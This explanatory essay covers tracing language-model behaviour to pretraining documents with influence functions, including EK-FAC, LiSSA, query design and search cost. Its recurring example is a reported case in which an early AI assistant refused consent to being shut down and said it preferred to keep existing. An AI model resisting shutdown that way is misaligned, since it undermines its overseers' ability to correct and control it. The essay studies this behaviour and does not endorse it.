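# Tracing Language Model Behavior in New Situations Back to Pretraining Documents

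## What it means to trace a behavior to training documents

Training data attribution is a family of methods for working out which training documents contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior, and how much each contributed. Researchers apply it to large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, mostly through influence functions. These statistically estimate how a model's behavior would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training. AI safety researchers are mainly interested in behavior that nobody deliberately wrote into the training examples.

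Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined one such case in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An early AI research assistant at Anthropic received a message saying that an experiment was over and that the staff needed to shut it down but wanted its consent first. The assistant refused, replying that it enjoyed living and learning and "would prefer to continue existing". Nobody has reported training it to answer that way, and Grosse and colleagues found no near-identical sentences in the part of the training text they searched. The texts that ranked as most influential were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, which is a first clue to where the reply came from.

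### How text ends up in a model's behavior

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it gave that token a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of text, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each document therefore affects the model through a series of small changes to the parameters.

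Pretraining applies this procedure to a vast and mostly unselected corpus of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set of examples that the developer chose in order to get a particular kind of behavior, such as polite and harmless answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Only 1.6 billion of those tokens, or roughly one in 2,900, come from the stages after pretraining that teach the model how to respond.

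In the shutdown case, the assistant that refused was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on smaller models that had only been pretrained. Their results bear on how the refusal became one of the responses a model could give before fine-tuning, but they don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply rather than another.

It is hard to say what counts as a new situation for a model trained on trillions of tokens. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and uses a toy setting, a model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo is almost guaranteed to be new to the model. A web-scale corpus offers no such guarantee. Wording is also a poor guide to novelty, because a paragraph can look original in a word search and still be close in meaning to something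 in the corpus. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared model outputs with the whole pretraining corpus by meaning instead of shared words, and found that models draw on training text over much longer stretches than earlier work had reported.

For alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, a narrower sense of "new" is more useful, in which a situation is new if no fine-tuning example addresses it. The shutdown question was probably new in this sense, even though pretraining text includes decades of fiction and argument about machines and off switches.

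### Three meanings of "comes from"

The claim that a behavior comes from a document may mean that the document contains the output word for word. A literal match like this is the easiest to check. Liu and colleagues built a tool that searches the entire OLMo corpus for such matches, using an alphabetically sorted index of every position in the training text to look up any string quickly. For each reply, the tool finds the passages that occur verbatim in the corpus, keeps the longest and rarest, and shows the source documents within about five seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the reply.

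*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral judgments across languages, gives reason to take the warning seriously. It ran the same tool on judgments from OLMo-2-32B and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself. Some of that gap may just reflect how short a decision is. Still, verbatim matches do little to explain why the model judged as it did.

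A second possible claim is that the document influenced the output, meaning that giving it more weight in training would make the output more probable. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains influence as how the trained parameters, and therefore the output, would change if one more copy of the document were added to the training data. A document can influence an output without sharing any phrases with it. The behavior has to be expressed as a quantity with a gradient, usually the log-probability of a completion given a prompt. That quantity is the query, and the ranked list of documents that a method returns for it is the trace.

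The strongest claim is the counterfactual one that the model would not show the behavior if the developer had trained it without the document. This is what most people mean by a cause. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, in which the developer trains the model again without the document and measures the difference. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) calls retraining experiments intractable for full-scale pretraining, since even a single run is expensive.

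These claims can be true of different documents. Suppose a small model is given the prompt "The museum will switch off its guide robot tonight. The robot replies:" and assigns a 40% probability to the continuation "Please let me stay on." The table shows three documents from its invented corpus, with invented numbers.

| Document | Contains the reply? | Probability with a second copy added | Probability after retraining without it |
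|---|---|---|---|
| A list of joke stickers for light switches | Yes | 41% | 39% |
| One of thirty stories about a night watchman who begs to keep his job | No | 45% | 36% |
| The only story in the corpus with a talking machine, a tram | No | 40% | 3% |

A word search returns the sticker list, which barely affects the behavior. An influence ranking puts the watchman story first, because more text about someone pleading to stay makes the robot's plea more likely. But deleting that story leaves twenty-nine others, and the behavior remains. After training, the model predicts the tram story almost word for word, so the story's loss and gradient are close to zero, and training on a second copy would barely change the model. But without the tram story, the corpus contains no machine that speaks, and the model continues the prompt with ordinary narration.

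The example also shows why a counterfactual claim has to specify which set of documents is removed. Removing all thirty watchman stories might make the plea disappear too, even though no single story was necessary.

A contrast similar to the first one in the table appears in real models. Chang and colleagues traced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers to passages in a corpus of 160 billion tokens. BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer when the model trains on them for one more step. Many of those passages did not state the fact, but reinforced what the model had learned about common names or the type of relation.

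Retraining is practical with small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training sentence with a chosen property, trained a second model on what remained, and checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. They concede that their design requires a property found in particular sentences. A model may instead learn a behavior from pieces scattered over many texts, in which case no deletion can isolate its source.

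### Why generalization moves the coverage problem

Alignment researchers care about this because no developer can write a rule or a training example for every situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that reward models, networks that learn from human feedback to score an agent's behavior, have to generalize appropriately from their training data because that data cannot include all possible outcomes.

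*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. In it, the company writes that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". Anthropic keeps a few hard constraints and otherwise prefers to cultivate judgment, accepting some loss of predictability. In the announcement, it wrote that models "need to be able to generalize" to judge well in novel situations.

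Anthropic argues in part that rules generalize too, sometimes badly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, and the constitution is a statement of intent, so it is not evidence that the company's preferred approach works.

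A critic could object that relying on generalization moves the coverage problem somewhere else. If a model behaves well in a case that no rule or example addressed, something else produced that behavior. The candidates are pretraining text that bears on the case and inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to settle on some solutions over others when the data allow several. A developer who relies on generalization is therefore relying on these two things, usually without having inspected either.

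Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) come close to this objection in *You Are What You Eat*, arguing that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which only indirectly shapes what the model learns. Two models can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on inputs outside it.

They add a more worrying possibility, in which the data do single out the intended behavior and training still misses it. The argument comes from a theory of Bayesian learning. With $n$ training samples, each candidate solution has a cost of roughly $\ell n + \lambda \log n$, where $\ell$ is its average loss per sample and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, and the learner favors the solution with the lower cost. Let a crude shortcut have a loss higher by $\delta$ than the intended solution and a complexity lower by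 $\Delta\lambda$. The shortcut wins as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\Delta\lambda = 10$, values chosen only for illustration, the shortcut is favored until about 117,000 samples. More data eventually favors the intended solution, but data is scarce for rare situations. This is a proof of concept, because real training uses gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later, as the theory would suggest.

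For a fine-tuned language model, the corpus and the inductive bias are not cleanly separate. Grosse and colleagues observe that fine-tuning leaves many solutions open, and that a complex body of information absorbed during pretraining determines which one the model learns. So pretraining text is part of the bias that shapes how the model generalizes from its alignment examples. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide experimental support in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effects weakened but persisted through later training.

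This doesn't make it a mistake to rely on judgment. A longer rulebook would also have gaps, and a web-scale corpus touches on far more situations than any rulebook could. But the objection does show that gaps remain, and that they now lie partly in billions of documents that no one has read. A model's implicit coverage is the range of situations that no alignment example addresses but in which pretraining text already shapes what the model does. This coverage can be harmful as well as helpful. If science fiction taught the assistant to plead for its life, then pretraining covered the shutdown question, but in a way the developers would not have chosen.

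### What a coverage audit has to answer

Attribution is the obvious candidate for inspecting the corpus side of the problem. A coverage audit would use the training data to determine which situations have implicit coverage and what kind, and it would have to answer three questions.

A trace tries to identify the training text that supports a behavior. According to Anthropic, near-identical passages would suggest that the model splices together text from its training data, while thematic matches, which share a theme or structure with the output but not its words, would suggest that it has learned something more abstract. An auditor would expect copied behavior to break easily under rewording and more abstract behavior to carry over to situations with no obvious resemblance to the source.

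A high score does not show that a document caused the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a document may score well because of some other feature it shares with the query. For example, a survival story might rank high for the shutdown reply because of its first-person pleading rather than its theme of survival. Testing for causation requires changing the training data and checking whether the behavior changes. Tice and colleagues did this for a whole category of text, but their experiment does not show which documents in the category were responsible for the effect.

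Attribution is hardest when no training text supports the behavior, because the method will still return a ranked list of documents. The auditor then has to infer absence from low scores or an incoherent list, but a faulty approximation can also produce both. When support really is missing, the behavior depends on inductive bias, and there is no document to find. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives an example. Many modern networks use activation functions made of straight-line pieces, so their outputs continue in a straight line far from the training data, and a learned reward would go to plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs. A search through the corpus would not reveal that behavior, because it comes from the architecture.

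## How an influence score is computed

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel used them in the 1970s to study how much a single data point can change an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. To compute a score, a researcher starts with the trained model and estimates how its parameters would shift if one document had extra weight in training. The researcher then estimates how that shift would change the probability the model assigns to the query.

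### Reweighting one document

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training documents and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on document $z$. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

If we give one document, $z_m$, an extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$, and the best parameters become a function of that weight, $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ is equivalent to adding a second copy of the document to the corpus, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ is equivalent to removing it.

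The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, shows how fast the optimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

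Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss $J$. The chain rule then carries the movement over to the query $f(\theta)$, for example the log-probability of a reply:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

This is the influence of $z_m$ on $f$, and one extra copy of the document changes the query by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$.

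The last factor, the document gradient, is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on the document. The minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. For a document that the model already predicts well, like the tram story in the museum example, this gradient and the score are both close to zero. The inverse Hessian rescales the movement, shrinking it in directions where the loss on the corpus rises steeply and stretching it where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the query gradient then keeps only the part of the movement that affects the behavior.

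Sign conventions for influence scores vary between papers. When the query is a log-probability, a positive score means that giving the document more weight makes the reply more probable. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead uses the loss on a test example, so a positive score there marks a harmful document. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the sign also flips depending on whether the formula describes adding or removing a document.

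The formula is also a straight-line approximation, in which removing a document has exactly the opposite effect of adding one. The tram story doesn't fit this approximation, because only removing it had a large effect.

### A worked example with two parameters

For example, a model might have two parameters and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.25. Moving the first parameter away from the optimum raises corpus loss sixteen times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The query gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the query rises equally with either parameter. Document A has loss gradient $(-2, 0)$ and document B has $(0, -0.5)$, so training on A would raise the first parameter and training on B would raise the second.

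Without the Hessian, the score is the negative dot product of the two gradients. A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, because A's gradient is four times as long. The Hessian divides A's score by 4 and B's by 0.25, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 2. The rest of the corpus strongly constrains the first parameter, so extra weight on A hardly moves it, while extra weight on B can move the second parameter a long way. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data, this correction favors influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly perturb the model.

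In practice, researchers also add a positive constant $\lambda$, the damping, to every diagonal entry before inverting, so that no direction has a curvature too close to zero. Damping has a large effect on the two documents.

| Curvature used | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Hessian, no damping | 0.5 | 2 | B |
| Hessian, damping of 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
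| Hessian, damping of 3 | 0.29 | 0.15 | A |

As the damping $\lambda$ grows, differences in curvature matter less, and the ranking approaches the one computed without a Hessian. So two auditors with the same model, corpus and query could name different documents as the main source of a behavior because they chose different values of $\lambda$.

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. In the example, this rule of thumb gives $\lambda \approx 0.21$ and keeps B well ahead, at 1.08 against 0.47. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that the agreement between scores and retraining often rises with the damping at first and then falls, so a value that is too small can be as bad as one that is too large. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) normally fixes $\lambda$ at 0.01, but also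 repeats its tests at values from 0.005 to 0.1. An auditor could also try several values and report which documents stay near the top of the trace at all of them.

### What replaces the classical derivation

The derivation above assumes a unique minimum, but large neural networks don't have one. Many different settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well, so the loss doesn't change in some directions. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. In the example, changing the second entry from 0.25 to 0 would mean dividing B's push by zero.

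Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so the equation differentiated in the derivation is false. The loss surface may even curve downward in some directions. If the second entry of the Hessian were $-0.25$, B would score $-2$, and a document whose training signal promotes the reply would look like the strongest evidence against it. The sign is wrong because the formula tracks any point where the gradient is zero, and with negative curvature that point is a maximum in that direction.

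Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the damped formula does estimate in such networks. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $h(\theta, x_i)$ the model's outputs on training input $x_i$. The PBRF is

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

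The function $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from their old values. If $\ell_i(u)$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs $u$, and $u^s$ are the old outputs, then

$$D_i(u, u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla \ell_i(u^s)^\top (u - u^s).$$

For a language model, the first term of the PBRF has the same effect as training on the corpus with the actual next tokens replaced by the probabilities the model already gives. The PBRF is the set of parameters the model would have if its loss on one document were lowered slightly while its parameters, and its predictions across the corpus, stayed close to where training left them.

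This repairs the derivation because $\theta^s$ is now a minimum by construction. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and can never be negative. Differentiating as before gives the formula that researchers use for language models:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s).$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the average of $J_i^\top H_i J_i$ over the training data. $J_i$ describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. $G$ is therefore the curvature the training loss would have if the outputs changed linearly with the parameters. The usual loss is convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative curvature, and adding $\lambda$ makes the curvature positive in directions where it was zero.

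Damping can now be interpreted as the strength of the penalty on moving the parameters. Bae and colleagues also relate damping to training time. Stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to this penalty, so a high $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to training the model for only a few more steps.

Bae and colleagues defend the new target against the possible objection that it was chosen to match what the method already computes. They argue that it is in one respect better than retraining. If a developer stopped training early and then continues it without one document, much of the change comes from the additional training, not from leaving out the document. They add that many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, don't require an exact match with retraining.

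The reply is convincing for those uses, but less so for an audit of whether a behavior would exist without certain texts. The PBRF stays close to the finished model, so it can't represent a model that would have developed differently from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events like the formation of complex circuits during training. In tests by Bae and colleagues on five image classifiers, the influence estimates correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99, and much more weakly with actual retraining.

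### Computing the inverse with EK-FAC or LiSSA

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its full Gauss-Newton Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. That matrix is too large to store or invert, but the score only requires the product of its inverse with one vector, the query gradient. Researchers compute this product once and take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient, so they solve only one inversion problem per query, however many documents they search.

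Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC) makes this possible by replacing $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. It has five steps.

1. Split the matrix by layer and ignore all interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block. Grosse and colleagues do this only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token's representation separately and contain most of the parameters. They treat the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed.
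2. For each layer, estimate two covariance matrices. At a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations $a$ and the gradient $s$ with respect to its outputs. The layer's block of $G$ is therefore the average of $aa^\top \otimes ss^\top$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Replace this average with $A \otimes S$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ the average of $ss^\top$. This would be exact if activations and gradients were independent.
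3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the principal directions of each matrix. Their Kronecker products, collected in a matrix $Q$, are the principal directions of $A \otimes S$.
4. Correct the eigenvalues. The older method, K-FAC, takes the curvature along each combined direction to be the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC goes back to the data and measures the average squared gradient along that direction, which gives a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$.
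5. Apply the damped inverse. Rotate the query gradient into the principal directions, divide each component by its corrected eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotate back:

$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx Q\,(\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} Q^\top v.$$

To make the average of the gradients in steps 2 and 4 equal $G$, researchers sample the next token from the model's own predictions. Ordinary training gradients use the next token from the training text instead.

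A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of $G$ has 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have only 17 million.

A layer with a single weight shows why the eigenvalues need correcting. Suppose the activation and the gradient are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the other half. Their squared product is 16 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 8. K-FAC treats the activation and the gradient as independent, so it averages their squares separately, gets 2 for each, and multiplies them to get 4. This underestimates the curvature by half because large activations and large gradients occur together. EK-FAC averages the squared product directly, which gives 8.

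*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error each shortcut adds in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. In an eight-layer network after 100 passes through the data, 58% of K-FAC's total error came from the uncorrected eigenvalues, 27% from the rest of the Kronecker approximation, 13% from ignoring interactions between layers, and under 3% from using the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. EK-FAC removes the eigenvalue error but keeps K-FAC's directions, which the paper found matched the true directions less well in deeper networks.

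Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the correction matters for the scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states that the correction improves influence estimates in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain in their language models and used plain K-FAC, which needs one fewer pass over the training data. They were testing whether high-scoring sentences had a particular property, and they worked with compressed gradients. Scores can become more accurate without much change in which sentences score highest.

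EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so a score is the sum of one term per layer, and each term splits further into one contribution per token of the document. This helps a reader find the influential passage in a long text. However, Grosse and colleagues warn that a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting that token, because the update at each position also depends on the rest of the sequence.

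The main alternative is LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which approaches the answer step by step. To multiply the inverse by a vector $v$, it starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. With enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v$.

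The two-parameter example shows how the number of LiSSA steps affects the scores. With $\alpha = 0.25$, no damping and an exact $G$ (here equal to the Hessian), the steep direction is correct from the start, so A scores 0.5 immediately. The flat direction converges slowly. After three steps B scores only 0.46, still below A. After ten steps it scores 1.02, about half its final score of 2. Stopping LiSSA early therefore acts like extra damping, as Bae and colleagues note, and can likewise reorder a trace.

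Each LiSSA step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and every query requires a new run. With EK-FAC, a researcher does the fit once per model, and each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is also much more accurate than LiSSA for large models. But their error bound relies on EK-FAC having found the true principal directions of $G$, and Hong and colleagues found that its estimates of these directions get worse with depth. LiSSA would reach the right answer if run for long enough, while EK-FAC's error is fixed once the fit is done.

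Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC by comparing it with the PBRF. They trained small networks on regression and image classification tasks, where they could compute the PBRF accurately, and calculated the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss for individual test examples. They then repeated the comparison for five queries, including the shutdown reply, on a language model with 810 million parameters, where they approximated the PBRF with a long run of ordinary optimization.

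In every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than a plain dot product of gradients did. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. On the language model, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the dot product had no noticeable relation to it.

This is good evidence that curvature matters and that EK-FAC handles it about as well as the slower method. It doesn't show that the scores identify causes, because they were compared with the PBRF, which is the quantity the formula approximates. The same limitation applies to later work that uses the PBRF as its reference, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of documents. The largest model Grosse and colleagues applied the method to was also about 64 times the size of the language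 model in the validation.

### Choosing the query

The formula works for any query $f$ that has a useful gradient. Accuracy, the most obvious measure of behavior, doesn't have one, because it counts only how often the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. A document that would raise the 40% to 41% would leave the accuracy on this question at zero. The gradient of accuracy is zero except where two answers are exactly tied, where it doesn't exist, so every document in the corpus would get a score of zero.

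The number of refusals among a model's sampled replies has no gradient, so a researcher has to replace it with something smooth to compute an influence score. The choice of replacement partly determines which documents the trace will contain.

The usual query is the log-probability of a whole completion, which is a sum over its tokens, so every token affects the score. The assistant's reply about being shut down contains a refusal, an expression of regret, several first-person statements about enjoying life and a fair amount of ordinary grammar. A document can get a high score by making any of these more probable. The query also covers only one of the ways the model might have refused.

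*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) argues that queries based on a single example favor documents that resemble it on the surface. Adding up the log-probabilities of many differently worded refusals would reduce the weight of any one phrase, but features the refusals share, such as a polite tone, would still affect the score.

A contrast between two completions removes what they have in common. Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtract the influence on the incorrect sentence $s^-$ from the influence on the correct one $s^+$:

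$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-).$$

If the scores have not been rescaled, this is the same as tracing the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A document's two scores cancel out if it supports both sentences equally, for instance because it is about boys getting hurt.

For the shutdown reply, an auditor could contrast the refusal with an answer that gives consent. Suppose a story about a talking computer has an influence of 0.30 on the refusal and 0.28 on the consent. Its contrast score is the difference, only 0.02, even though the story may have helped the model learn that a machine can answer such a question at all. Another document might have no influence on the refusal and $-0.15$ on the consent. Its contrast score is 0.15, so it ranks far above the story even though it doesn't make the refusal more probable. The result also depends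 on which alternative the auditor picks, and an open-ended reply has many alternatives.

A third kind of query leaves the wording of the output aside and looks inside the model. The activations at layer $\ell$ are the intermediate numbers $a_\ell(x; \theta)$ that the model computes there for an input $x$. Kowal and colleagues look for a direction $v$ among these activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". They find it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The query is then how strongly the activations point in that direction:

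$$f_v(x; \theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x; \theta).$$

This has a gradient, and it can represent a trait that shows up in many wordings. Kowal and colleagues report that it identified fine-tuning data behind misaligned traits better than completion queries did.

However, a document that strengthens the activation does not necessarily change what the model writes. The parameters in layers after $\ell$ have no effect on the activation, so their gradient is zero and the score omits a document's effect on those layers. The direction may also represent something that often accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. Finally, the researcher has to name the concept before searching. For the shutdown reply, an auditor would have to choose whether to look for self-preservation or disobedience, and the two directions could lead to quite different documents.

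## Choosing a tracing method and what it costs

Once the EK-FAC fit is done, a single influence score takes little compute. A trace takes a lot because the corpus is large and scoring each document requires computing its gradient, which is about as much work as training on the document.

### The cost of searching everything

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which turns text into predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many operations, because at each layer it has to work out how the loss depends on the layer's inputs as well as on its weights. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

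$$C \approx 6PT$$

operations. A search of the whole corpus runs the same forward and backward passes over the same tokens and only skips the parameter updates, so it costs about as much as pretraining.

For OLMo-2-32B, with 32 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, this comes to about $8.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 613,000 hours, so a thousand of them would take almost 26 days. In the simplest implementation, all of this computation serves a single query. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers typically have to recompute the training gradients for each new query. The gradients are too large to store, since each has as many entries as the model has parameters.

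An auditor could trace a smaller model instead, which reduces the compute needed in proportion to the model's size. But Grosse and colleagues found that the kind of document ranked highest in a trace changes with model size, so the smaller model's trace may not describe the larger one.

### Searching fewer documents

One way to reduce computation is to discard most of the corpus before computing gradients. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a search score that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Filtering a billion documents of similar length down to 10,000 cuts the gradient computation by a factor of 100,000.

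However, the filter also determines what the trace can contain. In the museum example, a word filter would keep the sticker list, which contains the robot's reply, and would probably discard the night watchman stories, which share its theme but few of its words. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether the model copied the reply or learned something more abstract, because the filter removes much, though not all, of the evidence for abstraction. For the shutdown reply, the top document that Grosse and colleagues found in the filtered data was a dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person, with no machine in it. But the filter may have discarded better thematic matches that shared fewer words with the query.

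Random sampling avoids this bias toward shared words, but it will probably miss any particular document. A 1% sample has a 1% chance of including the most influential document in the corpus and a 63% chance of including at least one of the top hundred. That is good enough for behavior that many documents support, and Grosse and colleagues found influence to be spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a handful. But if a behavior depends on one or two texts, such as the tram story, a 1% sample will almost always miss them.

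Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their pretraining corpus and think they probably missed sequences more influential than those they found. Chang and colleagues say that earlier searches of pretraining data for large models, including a study of mathematical reasoning, also used small subsets of the corpus and fewer than 100 queries.

### Sharing one pass among many queries

Query batching searches every document but shares the computation among many queries. The researcher prepares the query gradients in advance and holds them in memory. The search then goes through the corpus once, scoring each document's gradient against every query before discarding it. Grosse and colleagues shared the computation among dozens of queries this way.

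Memory limits the number of queries, because a query gradient is as large as the part of the model it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore also used low-rank approximations, which replace a large matrix with a few pairs of vectors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full gradient has 67 million entries. An approximation with 32 pairs of vectors needs about 655,000, roughly a hundredth as many.

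Batching loses less accuracy than the other shortcuts because it leaves the document gradients uncompressed. But the auditor has to choose all the queries before seeing any results. If the first trace of a refusal suggests a follow-up, such as contrasting the refusal with an answer that gives consent, the auditor has to run another pass through the corpus.

### Storing compressed gradients

TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' gradient-based method, solves this problem by computing every document's gradient once and saving a compressed copy. Their fact-tracing results come from using it to search all 160 billion tokens of C4, a collection of 365 million passages of English web text, without filtering or sampling. TrackStar processes each passage and each query as follows.

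1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all parameters except the token embeddings, the table that converts tokens into vectors. For a query, count only the loss on the completion.
2. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size during training, $\sqrt{V}$, which the training algorithm has already estimated. This stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating, and amounts to a simple curvature correction for each parameter separately.
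3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by multiplying it by fixed matrices of random numbers. Random projections like this roughly preserve dot products. Chang and colleagues group the layers into eight blocks, treat the attention and multilayer perceptron weights of each block separately, and compress each of the resulting sixteen matrices to $64 \times 64$ numbers.
4. Apply a second curvature correction, $R^{-1/2}$, in the compressed space. The matrix $R$ mixes statistics from training passages with statistics from the queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all have in common, such as the wording of a prompt template.
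5. Rescale the result to length 1.

The score is then the dot product of the two compressed gradients:

$$\text{score}(z_m, z_q) = \frac{g(z_m) \cdot g(z_q)}{\lVert g(z_m)\rVert \, \lVert g(z_q)\rVert}, \qquad g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P_d\, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $P_d$ is the random projection.

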